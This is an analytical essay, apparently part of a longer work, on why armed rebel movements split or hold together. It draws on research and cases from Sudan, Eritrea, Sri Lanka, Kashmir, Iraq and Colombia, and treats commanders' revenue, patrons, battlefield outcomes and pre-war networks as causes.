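A discontented commander can also try to replace the leader. In a 2008 talk summarized in the Wilson Center's *Why Rebels Collide*, Michael Woldemariam, a political scientist who studies the Horn of Africa, described a movement as a bargain in which the leader provides benefits and other senior figures obey him in return. When the bargain breaks down, a coup is often the better remedy, because the winner gets the whole movement. A rival prefers to split when a coup is unlikely to succeed. In Woldemariam's data on African rebel groups, coups were rare and seldom succeeded.

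Tamm (2016), in *Rebel Leaders, Internal Rivals, and External Resources*, argues that whether a movement stays united depends on the balance of power between the leader and his internal rival, which foreign governments can change by choosing whom to supply. A leader who is much stronger than his rival can hold the movement together. As outside support shifts the balance towards the rival, a coup or a split becomes more likely. Tamm's cases include the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), which fought the Sudanese government from 1983, and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah.

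For eight years, Ethiopia's military government gave the SPLM/A's leader, John Garang, bases, weapons and a radio station. Garang used this position to imprison several rivals, including his deputy. The Ethiopian government fell in May 1991. In August, three senior commanders based at Nasir, including Riek Machar and Lam Akol, announced that they had removed Garang. Most of the army stayed with him, so the attempted coup became a split. The Wilson Center summary cites the SPLA as an example of a movement that divided because a coup failed. Sudan's government then armed the Nasir faction against Garang.

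The commanders at Nasir accused Garang of ruling as a dictator and wanted independence for the south, while he officially sought a reformed, united Sudan. Ethnicity also mattered, since Garang was a Dinka and Machar a Nuer. Revenue held by commanders seems to have mattered little. Machar had some access to cattle and relief food, but Sudan did not export oil until 1999. The timing suggests that the split resulted from the loss of Garang's patron, which left him less able to reward supporters and punish opponents. Arms from Khartoum then helped the Nasir faction survive, much as a private income might have.

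Hezbollah also had a senior dissident, Subhi al-Tufayli, who lost the post of secretary-general in 1991 and opposed the movement's decision to stand in Lebanon's 1992 elections. He had a real following in the Bekaa valley, where he launched a protest campaign in 1997 that he called the revolution of the hungry. Hezbollah expelled him in 1998, and he went into hiding after his supporters clashed with the Lebanese army. He never built an armed movement that could compete with Hezbollah. Iran continued to finance and arm Hezbollah's leadership, and no other government offered Tufayli comparable support.

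The two cases suggest that a quarrel becomes dangerous when the rival can find another supplier. They are weaker evidence about income from mines and checkpoints, because the resources that mattered came from states. A commander's own income should also help him survive alone, but it may not help him much to seize the leadership. If so, revenue held by commanders should lead to splits more often than to coups. A large treasury at headquarters should have the opposite effect, because it gives a rival something to capture.

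### Victories, defeats and stalemates

Woldemariam (2018) argues in *Insurgent Fragmentation in the Horn of Africa* that armed movements break apart when they lose or gain territory and hold together during a stalemate. Earlier research had linked fragmentation to defeat. In Woldemariam's account, defeat creates a commitment problem (the leader can no longer make believable promises), while victory reduces the threat that made rivals cooperate. Woldemariam (2016) had already made this argument about the Eritrean war in *Battlefield Outcomes and Rebel Cohesion*, calling the pattern "cohesive stalemates".

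Under the inequality, the commander can also leave without any change in his income. He owes 30, and membership is worth 45 to him. If a defeat makes the leader's promises worthless and B falls from 20 to 0, the total drops to 25 and he leaves. If a victory removes most of the danger from the government and K falls from 25 to 5, the total also drops to 25 and he leaves. In a stalemate, he still needs protection and can still hope for a reward, so he stays.

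Woldemariam collected data on 171 African rebel organizations active between 1946 and 2006. A third of them fragmented at least once, according to The Monkey Cage's *There's been a historic shift in Ethiopia-Eritrea relations* (2018), which summarizes Woldemariam's book. That count includes organizations that lost groups of members to the government, as well as those that split. The book's detailed evidence comes from Ethiopia, Eritrea and Somalia. The Eritrean Liberation Front, for example, lost territory in 1967 and suffered ideological struggles. It held its ground from 1971 to 1973 without fragmenting, then gained territory rapidly in 1975, when its leaders began fighting among themselves.

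The ELF's internal history complicates the first two steps. The zones were already quarrelling over territory and refusing to help one another by October 1966, five months before the Ethiopian offensive, so defeat worsened these divisions but cannot have started them. The Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 closed the Red Sea shipping lane and interrupted Arab aid, so the ELF lost land and supplies at about the same time.

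The defeat also led some commanders to unite. In June 1968, all five zone commanders met to discuss unity, and the three better-off zones agreed to support the two poorer ones. The exiled leaders tried to prevent further meetings, and Zones One and Two did not attend them. In September, Zones Three, Four and Five merged their forces under a provisional leadership inside Eritrea. Zone Four's commander gave up his separate command even though his zone was one of the better-off ones. In 1970, however, three groups broke away from the ELF and later formed the Eritrean People's Liberation Front.

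The ELF and the breakaway groups also fought each other during the stalemate, so Tedla describes 1970 to 1974 as a time of fragmentation and civil war. Woldemariam may still be right that the ELF itself did not divide again between 1971 and 1973. But its most discontented members had already left, and it held its first congress in November 1971, so departures and reform may explain why it did not split just as well as the stalemate does. A theory in which both victory and defeat cause fragmentation is also hard to refute unless the researcher decides beforehand how much territory can change hands in a period that counts as a stalemate.

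Some of the effect of victory on fragmentation could be due to local revenue. A movement that captures towns and roads gives some of its commanders new people to tax, so R rises just as K falls. If victory matters because the threat recedes, movements should fragment as readily after capturing empty desert as after capturing a market town. If revenue matters, they should fragment more readily after capturing the town, and the commander who controls it should be among the first to leave. Defeat usually reduces local revenue, so splits after defeats are much harder to attribute to commanders' incomes.

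Woldemariam's early data also pose a problem for the revenue hypothesis. After the Cold War, the superpowers cut their support for many armed movements, which gave rebels more reason to live off local resources. If commander-held revenue were a major cause of splits, splits should have become more common. The Wilson Center summary reports that Africa had more rebel organizations after the Cold War but fewer cases of fracture. The comparison is crude, because many other things changed around 1990 and Woldemariam counted only formal departures, which leaves out cases like LURD.

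### Quarrels over power, religion and ethnicity

Few of the dissidents in these cases said they were leaving to keep the taxes they collected. Machar wanted Garang's job and a different war aim, Tufayli opposed taking part in elections, and Kahsai feared for his life. Stern (2022), in *Why Do Rebels Split?*, likewise traces factions to access to power, arguing that they emerge in a centralized movement when leaders keep ambitious junior members out of senior decision-making bodies. A sceptic could conclude that money only enables quarrels that begin over something else.

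The inequality can include such quarrels. Let D be what a commander would give up to be free of a leader he hates or considers a heretic. He now stays if B + K ≥ rR + D. If B + K is 45 and the remittance is 30, he stays despite a grievance worth 10 but leaves over one worth 20, unless the leader cuts the remittance to 25. If the grievance is worth 60, he leaves even if he owes nothing.

Two commanders who owe nothing and share the same grievance, worth 20, can still choose differently. One depends on the leader for ammunition and protection, so his B + K is 45 and he stays. The other buys ammunition and pays his men from his own checkpoint, so his B + K is 15 and he leaves. Neither quarrel began over money, but money determined which one ended in a split. The sceptic is right about how such quarrels begin but underrates the means of leaving. Almost every movement has ambitious deputies and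 ethnic or doctrinal disputes, yet most of the movements in Woldemariam's data never fragmented.

The order of events can help show whether money also starts quarrels. If income only enables departures, disputes should be about as common in rich districts as in poor ones, but more of those in rich districts should end in a split. If income causes disputes, they should begin soon after a mine opens or a leader demands a larger share, even between men who previously got on well.

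This test will not work for some disputes because the money is itself the grievance. When the ELF's central office kept Asmara's contributions, it took revenue from a Christian zone in a movement whose leaders were almost all Muslims. A fighter in Zone Five could correctly have seen this as an injustice about money, religion or power.

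## Why factions fight each other and what this does to a war

Commanders stay in a movement partly because they fear what their comrades would do to them if they left, and this fear is often reasonable. While two commanders serve the same leader, he can award a disputed mine to one and compensate the other. After a split, nobody has the authority to settle the dispute, and each commander has an army he can use to fight for the mine.

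### Mines, road junctions and promises

Factions can fight over revenue even if neither wants revenge. Two factions could split the revenue from a gold mine equally, but each would have to know how much the other's men had dug, and neither is likely to let a rival's clerks count. If both charge tolls at a road junction, traders may take another route, so each faction would earn more if the other disappeared. A leader with authority over both could set a single toll and divide the revenue.

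Even a fair division may not last if one faction is about to become stronger. Suppose two equally strong factions share a junction that will earn 100 in all, 10 of it this year. A fight would cost each side 10, and the winner would take everything. Each can expect 40 from fighting (half of 100, minus 10), so both prefer an equal division, which gives each 50.

Now suppose one faction also owns a gold mine, and by next year it will have bought enough weapons to win four fights out of five. Next year, a fight over the remaining 90 will be worth only 8 to the poorer faction, so its rival won't have to offer more than that. Even if the poorer faction keeps all of this year's tolls, it will get 18 by waiting, so it does better to attack now, while the odds are even.

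The richer faction could promise to keep sharing equally, and both would gain if its rival believed the promise, but nobody can enforce it. The richer faction could instead pay at least 22 in cash today, though its rival might spend the money on weapons. In this example, the danger comes from the expected change in strength. A faction that has always been richer gives its neighbour no special reason to attack this year, so the risk should be highest just after a split or the discovery of a new source of income.

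*Civil War Termination* (2013) uses a similar problem to explain why civil wars last so long. The median war between states since 1945 lasted less than three months, compared with about seven years for civil wars. Rebels who make peace with a government usually have to disarm, after which they cannot punish it for breaking its word. States keep their armies after a peace deal, which makes agreements over small pieces of territory easier to sustain. Two factions that both stay armed are in a similar position to states, so a truce between them is possible, but it becomes fragile when one side expects to grow much stronger or when the war is about to end.

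### What a global comparison found

In *Rebels against Rebels* (2012), the first worldwide statistical study of fighting between rebel groups, Fjelde and Nilsson argued that income from natural resources invites attack because a rival can take it by force. A group can capture a poppy field and take the crop, but it does not gain the loyalty of another movement's supporters by capturing their village. In north-east India, for example, one Naga rebel faction taxed goods passing through the Dimapur area and violently resisted two other factions that challenged its control.

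Fjelde and Nilsson studied civil conflicts from 1989 to 2007 that had at least two rebel groups, since a lone group has no rebel rival to fight. Their data cover 88 groups in 37 conflicts, with one observation per group per year, or 752 in total. They counted a group as fighting other rebels in a given year if the clashes caused at least 25 battle deaths. Twenty-five groups met this threshold at least once, for a total of 67 group-years.

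The table gives their estimates of how each condition changes a group's yearly risk of such fighting if the group is otherwise typical of the sample. These risks are well below the overall rate of about 9% because a typical group lacks most of the conditions that raise it.

| Condition | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug cultivation in the conflict zone | 0.58% | 3.29% |
| Gemstone production in the conflict zone | 0.58% | 0.26% |
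| Oil or gas in the conflict zone | 0.29% | 0.58% |
| Group controls territory | 0.55% | 1.36% |
| Group has at least about two thirds of all rebel troops | 0.52% | 1.90% |
| Group has no more than about a third of all rebel troops | 0.55% | 3.11% |
| Weak state | 0.57% | 2.36% |

The evidence on drug cultivation supports the resource argument, but the size of the increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about a quarter of a percentage point to more than ten points. The estimate for oil is also positive but statistically weak. The estimate for gemstones is negative, and also weak in the preferred model. Small groups can easily extract both gems and drugs, so ease of looting cannot explain why the two results differ.

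Fjelde and Nilsson suggest that the difference may come from how they measured the two goods. They recorded drug cultivation at the outbreak of the conflict but gemstone production year by year, and fighting may interrupt mining. Rebels may also mine instead of fighting, or cooperate with rivals to keep the gemstone trade going. Any of these explanations could be right, but only one of the three tests clearly supports the resource argument.

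The resource data also describe the conflict zone, not the land each group holds, so a group could operate far from the poppy fields and still count as fighting in a drug-producing area. The data do not show whether leaders or commanders collected the money, so the study cannot test whether revenue is more dangerous when commanders hold it than when leaders do.

The results for territory and strength are more consistent. A group that controls territory has more to lose to a rival and fewer government troops to worry about. Strong groups may want to remove competitors before peace talks, while weak groups may fight for recognition or be easy targets. The data do not show who attacked first, so they cannot separate the two explanations for weak groups. Fjelde and Nilsson measured state weakness by a mixture of democratic and autocratic institutions, and got a very similar result when they used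 low national income instead. The number of rebel groups in a conflict had no significant effect.

Support from a foreign government also raised the risk of fighting between groups. A patron who supplies only the leader can hold a movement together, as Ethiopia did for John Garang, but the same support may also equip the movement to attack neighbouring groups.

The study covers fighting between separate groups, including clashes between a rebel group and a faction that has broken away from it, but excludes clashes between commanders who still belong to one organization. Its estimates can therefore help explain what happens after a split, but not why the split occurred.

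### Choosing allies by their size

Factions in a war with several sides can also form alliances against one another. Christia argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) that they look for an alliance large enough to win but small enough to leave each member a good share of power afterwards.

Suppose three factions have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,500 fighters, and any side with more than half of all the fighters will win. The smallest faction can win with either of the others. If allies divide the spoils in proportion to their numbers, the smallest faction gets a third by joining the largest and about 45% by joining the middle one, so it prefers the weaker partner. If the largest faction then recruits another 1,000 fighters, it can win alone, and the others may have to accept whatever terms it offers.

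The smallest faction also has to think about its safety. No outside authority can make a victorious ally share power, and a strong ally may purge its partners once it no longer needs them. Christia argues that a weaker partner will therefore often change sides when its own alliance is close to winning, which prolongs the war. According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, the Afghan commander Malik turned against the Taliban two days after joining them because he saw that his group would have less power than he had hoped.

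In Christia's data on 53 civil wars with several parties, at least one alliance changed in 45 (85%). In the average war, 46% of the original groups suffered an internal split or takeover. Christia reasons that ethnicity and religion change too slowly to explain such frequent changes in alliances, and that leaders choose their allies first and find a shared identity afterwards. The frequent changes are good evidence that identity does not fix alliances, but weaker evidence that calculations of power explain them, because personal feuds and pressure from patrons can change just as quickly.

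Christia applies similar reasoning within groups. A group often contains regional factions that existed before the war, each with its own local leader. Victories persuade these leaders that they are on the winning side, while defeats that hurt some factions more than others encourage them to leave. Woldemariam, who studies the Horn of Africa, also expects defeat to divide a movement, but unlike Christia he expects victory to divide it too.

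*Who Joins and Who Fights?* (2020) supports part of Christia's argument. It found that informal coalitions are more likely when the partners are similar in strength and their combined power is not too great. But in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (2013), a published discussion of Christia's book by McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, the political scientist Costantino Pischedda pointed out that rebels often fight each other when they are far from winning. Algeria's National Liberation Front destroyed a rival nationalist movement in the 1950s, when it had at most 20,000 regular fighters and France had 400,000 troops in the country. The two main Eritrean movements clashed in 1975 and 1980, when Ethiopia had the upper hand.

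Pischedda suggests that rebel groups fight each other to dominate the rebel side before they take on the state. If two groups recruit from the same people, the winner may absorb the loser's fighters and supporters. This explanation fits factions of one former movement particularly well, since they usually share a recruiting base. Christia's theory seems to work best when several armies of comparable size could each hope to win as part of an alliance.

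Ordinary fighters can also limit their commanders' choice of allies, because they may take identity more seriously than a commander who uses it only to justify his decisions. When the eastern commander of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, known as Karuna, broke away in 2004 and sided with the government, many eastern Tamils stayed loyal to the Tigers. Zachariah Mampilly, another contributor to the discussion, was in the area at the time and describes extensive killing between the two sides.

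### Less able to win and harder to defeat

According to Pischedda, the Tigers' split helped the Sri Lankan army defeat them in 2009. Government forces in Sudan made important gains after Garang's army split in 1991. In Iraq's Anbar province, local rebels turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq and joined American and Iraqi forces, which contributed to a sharp fall in insurgent activity. In all three cases the rebels lost part of their strength and the government gained an ally, so it is hard to say how much damage division alone would have done.

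Infighting can also produce a stronger movement, as it did in Algeria. The National Liberation Front used men and weapons against its rival but emerged as the main representative of Algerian nationalism, and it led the country to independence. The military effect of fragmentation therefore depends partly on whether one faction wins quickly. If several factions have their own mines and roads, none may be able to force the others to join it by cutting off their income, and the movement can keep losing men and weapons to infighting for years without uniting.

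Cunningham (2006) argues that wars last longer when they involve more veto players, meaning parties that can block a comprehensive settlement and continue the war on their own. With more veto players, fewer agreements satisfy everyone, and it is harder to judge who is winning. Each may also delay, hoping to get the best terms by signing last. Using monthly data on the parties to civil wars begun since the Second World War, Cunningham found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of a war.

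Cunningham reported in a summary for a University of Oxford politics blog that an additional veto player can reduce the chance of a war ending at any given time by two thirds. If a war with two veto players had a 15% chance of ending each year, it would last about seven years on average. A third veto player could reduce the chance to 5% and extend the average to twenty years. Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, also reported that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

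A split adds a veto player only if the breakaway faction can keep fighting on its own. A commander with 200 men and no supplies can protest against a peace agreement, but he cannot carry on the war alone. If he controls a profitable checkpoint, he may be able to buy food and ammunition long after his former leader has signed. Revenue controlled by individual commanders may therefore lengthen a war even if it did not cause the original split.

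Local revenue can keep a small army alive without making it a threat to the capital. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *It Takes Two*, argue that strong rebels tend to produce short wars and government concessions because they pose a serious military threat. Weak rebels can prolong a war if they operate in remote areas where the government cannot finish them off. If a movement of 10,000 fighters divided into four factions of 2,500, each living off its own valley, the government would no longer fear losing the capital, so it would have less reason to make concessions. But it would have to conquer four valleys or reach four agreements, and no single leader could order all the fighters to stop.

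The correlation between the number of parties and the length of a war may exaggerate this effect. Long wars give movements more time to divide, and a weak state may both encourage infighting and make the war hard to end. *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars* (2012) reports a computer simulation in which fragmentation did not always lengthen wars and often led to negotiated agreements. A government may give up less by satisfying several weak factions one after another than by sharing power with one strong movement. This outcome is possible under the simulation's assumptions, but the historical data suggest that it is not the usual one.

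### Civilians between the factions

Competition between armed groups can endanger the people who live among them. Residents of territory held by one group know whom to obey, but where two groups compete, each may punish villagers for paying taxes or giving information to the other. Dorff (2022) argues in *Network competition and civilian targeting* that civilians suffer more violence when any two armed actors in a war are more likely to fight each other, regardless of how many actors there are. By this argument, four factions that leave each other alone may be less dangerous to civilians than two that fight constantly.

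Armed groups may also use more terrorism when they compete with one another for attention and support. *Introducing ViNSAR* (Conrad 2023) found support for this theory in data on hundreds of groups in Africa and Asia between 1990 and 2015. The data cover denunciations and threats between groups as well as violence.

*Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint* reaches a different conclusion about groups that physically attack their rivals. Using data on 290 organizations from 1970 to 2018, it argues that this extreme competition leads groups to direct a smaller share of their high-profile attacks at poorly protected civilians. Fighting a rival uses up resources and makes a group more dependent on civilian support, so the group has more to lose from brutality. The findings can all be true, because that share can fall while beatings and killings in contested villages increase. The argument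 also assumes that a group needs the population, and a faction that lives on gold or drugs may need it much less.

Civilians can also suffer when a commander changes sides, because his former allies may treat his region as enemy territory. In October 2024 a senior commander of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force at war with the army, defected to the army in Gezira state. Between 22 and 28 October, attacks across 50 villages in Gezira and neighbouring Sennar killed about 1,000 people, according to TIMEP (2025), a research institute that studies the Middle East.

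### Peace agreements with a divided movement

Peace talks can create new factions. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020), in *Fueling Factionalism?*, argue that negotiations worsen existing divisions within a rebel group. A movement can split when members object to talking at all, to the terms of an agreement or to how the parties carry it out. A commander whose income depends on holding a mine has a reason to object to an agreement that would return the mine to the state.

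The United Nations has had less success in wars with more than two parties. Cunningham's Oxford summary compares 27 peacebuilding missions from an earlier study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis. The missions succeeded in 10 of 16 two-party wars but only 3 of 11 wars with more parties. With so few missions, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in eight, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

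Rudloff and Findley (2016), in *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence*, provide stronger evidence about what happens after a war. Using two datasets of civil wars since the Second World War, they matched wars in which an armed group had splintered with otherwise similar wars in which none had. Peace was shorter after the wars with splits. They attribute this to the splinter groups, which may become "spoilers" that use violence to undermine a settlement. Matching can account only for differences the researchers measured, so an unusually bitter dispute could still have caused both the split and the return to war.

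A government that divides its opponents may win the war more easily, but the peace that follows may be shorter. Buying one commander's loyalty weakens the movement he leaves, but it also preserves his army and shows other commanders that keeping an army can bring rewards.

*Either with us or against us* (2026) documents selective violence against demobilized rebels when their former groups fragment. This violence gives fighters who are still armed a reason to stay with a faction that can protect them, even if they would otherwise accept a peace agreement.

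## Why some movements with local income stay united

From about 1980, the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla movement, taxed coca in remote areas where its leaders could see little of what local units collected. Many of its commanders had the means to leave, yet in 2016 most of the movement followed its leaders into a peace agreement. The right-wing militias of the United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia (AUC) also lived off coca, but Masullo (2015), in *Book Review*, describes them as highly fragmented, and in several regions their members took up arms again after demobilizing. The FARC's cohesion suggests that a lucrative local crop is not enough on its own to divide a movement.

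### Relationships older than the war

Staniland (2012), in *Organizing Insurgency*, argues that the effect of resource wealth on an armed group depends on the relationships its founders built it on. Some groups loot and quarrel when they become rich, while others buy better weapons and fight harder. Staniland (2014), in *Networks of Rebellion*, develops this argument into a general theory of why insurgent groups hold together or collapse.

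Two kinds of relationship matter in the theory: horizontal ties among leaders, formed for example through years in the same party or clerical school, and vertical ties between leaders and people in particular towns and villages. Founders of a rebellion have little time to create either, so they repurpose the ties they already have. An opposition party or a dissident student group suits this purpose better than a bowling league, because its members have already organized against the state.

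Groups fall into four types, depending on whether each kind of tie is strong or weak. The table gives Staniland's examples as listed by Shyam Hari P. (2016) in a review also titled *Networks of Rebellion*.

| Type | Ties among leaders | Ties to communities | Examples | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Strong | Strong | Viet Cong, Hezbollah, Provisional IRA | Overwhelming state pressure, careless expansion |
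| Vanguard | Strong | Weak | Bolsheviks in 1917, al-Qaeda in Iraq from 2004 | Loss of leaders, disobedient local units |
| Parochial | Weak | Strong | Pakistani Taliban, Libyan rebels of 2011–12 | Feuds among leaders |
| Fragmented | Weak | Weak | Italy's Red Brigades | Collapse |

Of the four types, a parochial group most closely resembles an alliance of warlords. Each local leader has loyal fighters and cooperative villagers, and has few obligations to the other leaders.

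Suppose a commander in an integrated movement captures a gold mine. He has known the leader for fifteen years, and party members in the nearby villages will report him if gold goes missing. His soldiers may also have joined through the party. A commander in a parochial movement captures the same mine with soldiers who are his cousins and neighbours, and nobody in the district would inform on him. The gold makes the first commander more useful to the movement, but it makes the second more independent of it. Whether local ties help or hurt the leader depends on whether the villagers trust the movement or only the local commander.

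A theory like this is easy to apply in hindsight, and a researcher who sees that a group stayed united may reason circularly that its ties must have been strong. In McAllister, Christia and colleagues (2015), *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 16*, a published discussion of Staniland's book, Fotini Christia doubts that anyone could identify a group's type during a war. Staniland replies that the book classifies several groups that were still fighting, including Hamas and the Afghan Taliban. Another reviewer, Idean Salehyan, finds the account of how groups change from one type to another too loose to refute. Staniland concedes that some of the proposed routes may seldom occur.

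### Kashmir: one patron, several movements

Between 1988 and 2003, several Kashmiri groups fought the same government and received money, training and other support from Pakistan, but they differed widely in discipline.

The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front (JKLF) began as a close circle of middle-class intellectuals with few connections in the countryside, which makes it a vanguard group. Hizbul Mujahideen, which Staniland classifies as integrated, grew out of Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist political movement that was not deeply popular but had strong roots in many communities. India defeated both groups. According to Salehyan's summary, the loss of leaders did more damage to the JKLF, while Hizbul Mujahideen failed when Indian forces cut its ties to local communities.

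From about 1990, Pakistan increasingly favoured Hizbul Mujahideen, which wanted Kashmir to join Pakistan, over the JKLF, which wanted independence. The JKLF's leader in the valley, Yasin Malik, renounced violence in 1994, and the movement split the next year. By then it had lost Pakistan's support and many of its leaders, so its weak rural ties cannot fully explain the split.

Hizbul Mujahideen had a serious dispute of its own in 2000, when its chief commander in the valley, Abdul Majid Dar, declared a ceasefire that the leader in Pakistan soon cancelled. The movement later expelled Dar, and gunmen killed him in 2003. DW reports that the group's influence has waned in recent years, particularly after the deaths of key commanders. According to the theory, vulnerability to the loss of leaders is a weakness of vanguard groups. Defenders of the theory can answer that Hizbul Mujahideen had already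 lost its local ties and become more like a vanguard group, but that answer is persuasive only if someone measured the ties before the commanders died.

The Kashmir comparison is also only a limited challenge to the revenue explanation, because money from Pakistan came from outside the war zone and much of it could pass through a leader's hands. Staniland (2010), in *Explaining cohesion, fragmentation, and control in insurgent groups*, a thesis covering 26 groups in nine civil wars, found that support from states and diasporas tends to centralize control. Lidow would expect the same of revenue held by leaders. The two theories disagree about the effect of money that commanders raise themselves, and Kashmir offers little evidence on that question.

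Groups that receive similar support from the same patron can also behave differently towards it. Popovic (2015), in *The Perils of Weak Organization*, compares Jaish-e-Mohammad and Lashkar-e-Taiba, two militant groups that Pakistan sponsored. Jaish attacked the Pakistani state while Lashkar remained obedient, and Popovic attributes this difference to the groups' organization.

### Sri Lanka: rivals that started out alike

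Tamil militants in Sri Lanka formed several groups in the 1970s and early 1980s, including the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE, or Tigers), the Tamil Eelam Liberation Organization (TELO) and the People's Liberation Organisation of Tamil Eelam (PLOTE), whose leader had broken with the Tigers. Only the Tigers became a disciplined army that could hold territory for years. In 1986 they eliminated TELO as a serious military rival by attacking it, killing its leader and hunting down its fighters. PLOTE went through deadly internal purges, and its own members assassinated its leader in 1989.

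The network theory only partly explains this outcome. Stähli, in *Sri Lanka's Tamil Network Dynamics*, reports from fieldwork that before the anti-Tamil riots of 1983 the groups were similar in structure, size, training and foreign support. By the mid-1980s, TELO was the most effective and innovative. An observer in 1985 who used each group's strength to predict which would survive might well have chosen the wrong one.

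Staniland acknowledges in the roundtable that the Tigers do not fit his book's account of how a vanguard group becomes integrated. Masullo explains that specific decisions by the Tigers' leaders let the group build an integrated organization without first building local ties. If good leadership can do this, pre-war relationships help a movement, but it can succeed without them.

Money and fear also helped the Tigers' leaders hold the movement together. Lidow notes that they expected every Tamil family in their territory to contribute, and that they received millions of dollars a year directly from Tamils abroad. Fighters carried cyanide capsules to avoid capture, and the leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, had his deputy executed in 1994 on suspicion of working for India. Even so, the eastern commander, Karuna, left in 2004 with thousands of fighters. The leaders accused him of misusing money,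 while he complained that northerners dominated the movement. Two decades of socialization as a Tiger had not removed his regional ties, which gave him an army to leave with. The main organization lasted as an army until May 2009, when government troops killed Prabhakaran and most of his senior officers.

### Keeping local money out of commanders' pockets

Leaders can change how their movement handles money, most directly by setting up a common treasury. Suppose ten units each need 60 a year to operate. One controls a trafficking route and collects 300, and the other nine collect 40 each. If all ten pay their income into one treasury, it receives 660, enough to give every unit its 60 and leave 60 for the leaders. The commanders of the nine poorer units have good reason to defend the arrangement because they gain from it.

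Under pooling, the rich commander gives up 240 of his 300. By the earlier inequality, a commander who valued membership at 45 would leave rather than pay more than 45. Pooling therefore works only if he feels bound to the movement, fears it, or never holds the 300 himself.

When tax collectors answer to the treasury and the commander only guards them, he can take revenue only by corrupting them or openly robbing his own movement. Written accounts let the treasury compare what traders paid with what arrived. In Lidow's model, deterring a single round of looting took a salary of 160 when the leader failed to detect three quarters of the looting. If audits cut the undetected share to one quarter, the salary falls to about 53.

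Rotation, the regular transfer of commanders between districts, keeps them from building a personal following. But a commander who expects a transfer has as little reason to preserve his district as one who expects the war to end, so it takes a higher salary to keep him from looting. Frequent rotation without audits could therefore increase looting even as it makes splits less likely.

Training can change what members want and what they tell their superiors. Lidow argues that soldiers who have trained together care about their reputation among comrades and about the reputation of the group. They are also more willing to report a thief, so the leader learns of misconduct he could not have seen himself. Punishment is still necessary, because a member can enjoy the group's good name while stealing in private, and if he escapes punishment, others have less reason to hold back.

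These methods only work if commanders already obey the leader to some degree. An auditor needs safe passage to the district, and a transfer order has no effect if the commander ignores it. A leader who introduces these methods while his commanders are poor may keep control after they capture something valuable. If he waits until one of them owns a gold mine, he may cause the split he wants to prevent. Staniland's argument is most convincing here, because founders who already trust one another can agree on common rules before there is much money to argue about.

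### The Islamic State's ledgers

The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose administrators kept unusually full records. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, studied captured ledgers from the western province of Anbar for 2005 and 2006. The provincial administration took in about $4.5 million in roughly a year, more than half of it from selling stolen goods such as generators and construction equipment. Local units raised the money, but the provincial treasury redistributed it among them and sent substantial sums out of the province. Administrators recorded salaries, transfers and equipment, and kept receipts.

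Pay seems to have done little to keep the fighters in the group. A member in Anbar received a base salary of about $41 a month, plus additions for his wife and children, which was less than ordinary households in the province earned. The group also promised to support the families of men who died or went to prison. Low wages may have discouraged recruits who wanted only money, while support for families made membership worth more to those who stayed. Ideology probably mattered more to these fighters than to LURD's in Liberia, though they also had reason to fear a group that killed suspected traitors.

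After 2014, when it ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria, the Islamic State used similar methods on a larger scale. Its accounts for one month around the start of 2015 in the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor list income of about $8.4 million, of which about 45% came from confiscations, 28% from oil and gas, and 24% from taxes. A separate natural resources department managed the oil and reported to the central leadership, so a provincial governor could not simply keep the proceeds from wells in his territory. By the definition used so far, this revenue was leader-held, even though it was all raised locally.

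The organization survived the death of its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006 and the loss of most of its senior leaders in 2010. Staniland's classification would predict that a vanguard group would find such losses harder to survive. Written procedures may have helped, because a new administrator could learn who was owed what without having known his predecessor. But keeping accounts did not protect the group from people it did not pay. Many of Anbar's tribes turned against it from 2006, some angry at killings and its interference in their smuggling. The group's weak local ties caused this opposition, as the classification would also predict.

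The Islamic State of Iraq's most important split came while it was growing. In 2011 its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, sent a trusted subordinate, Abu Muhammad al-Julani, to found a branch in Syria, and by Baghdadi's account gave him half of the treasury's money each month. The branch, Jabhat al-Nusra, soon had its own recruits, donors and local revenue. When Baghdadi announced in April 2013 that Nusra was merging with his organization, Julani refused and pledged allegiance directly to al-Qaeda's leader. Many of Nusra's fighters, especially foreigners, joined Baghdadi, and the two groups were at war within a year.

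Julani and Baghdadi shared an ideology, and Julani had served in the parent organization, but these ties did not keep them united. Julani commanded in a separate country, where Baghdadi's auditors had little reach, and he could appeal to a rival authority whom both men had recognized. He also had enough income to operate independently. He seems to have claimed independence when he did because the merger order would have taken his command from him.

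### The FARC's fronts and their quotas

The FARC divided its forces into regional units called fronts, which raised most of their own money from coca taxes, extortion and kidnapping. The leadership set each front a quota to send up, taking account of what its area could produce, and passed some of the money to poorer fronts. Finance officers kept accounts, and leaders moved commanders between units. Fighters received no wage, and the movement's tribunals could sentence a member to death for stealing its money. The political scientist Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín has contrasted this with the paramilitaries, who paid their fighters and let commanders enrich themselves. Some drug traffickers bought command of units in the AUC, a paramilitary federation.

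The FARC began with strong ties among its founders, many of whom came from communist peasant self-defence groups. By the 1990s it had grown far beyond those communities, and most of its fighters had joined as teenagers in places the founders hardly knew. Pre-war relationships alone cannot explain why these recruits obeyed. Years of communal life, political instruction and the threat of execution for desertion must have contributed, but nobody can reliably say how much each mattered.

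The FARC stayed united despite the deaths of five members of its seven-man Secretariat between March 2008 and November 2011. Its founder, Manuel Marulanda, died of natural causes, and the other four died violently, including one killed by his own bodyguard, who wanted the government's reward. The fronts still accepted the Secretariat's authority. In 2015, Masullo cited the FARC's record of keeping its unilateral ceasefires, including one of more than 60 days without an offensive action, as evidence that it could control its factions in a peace process.

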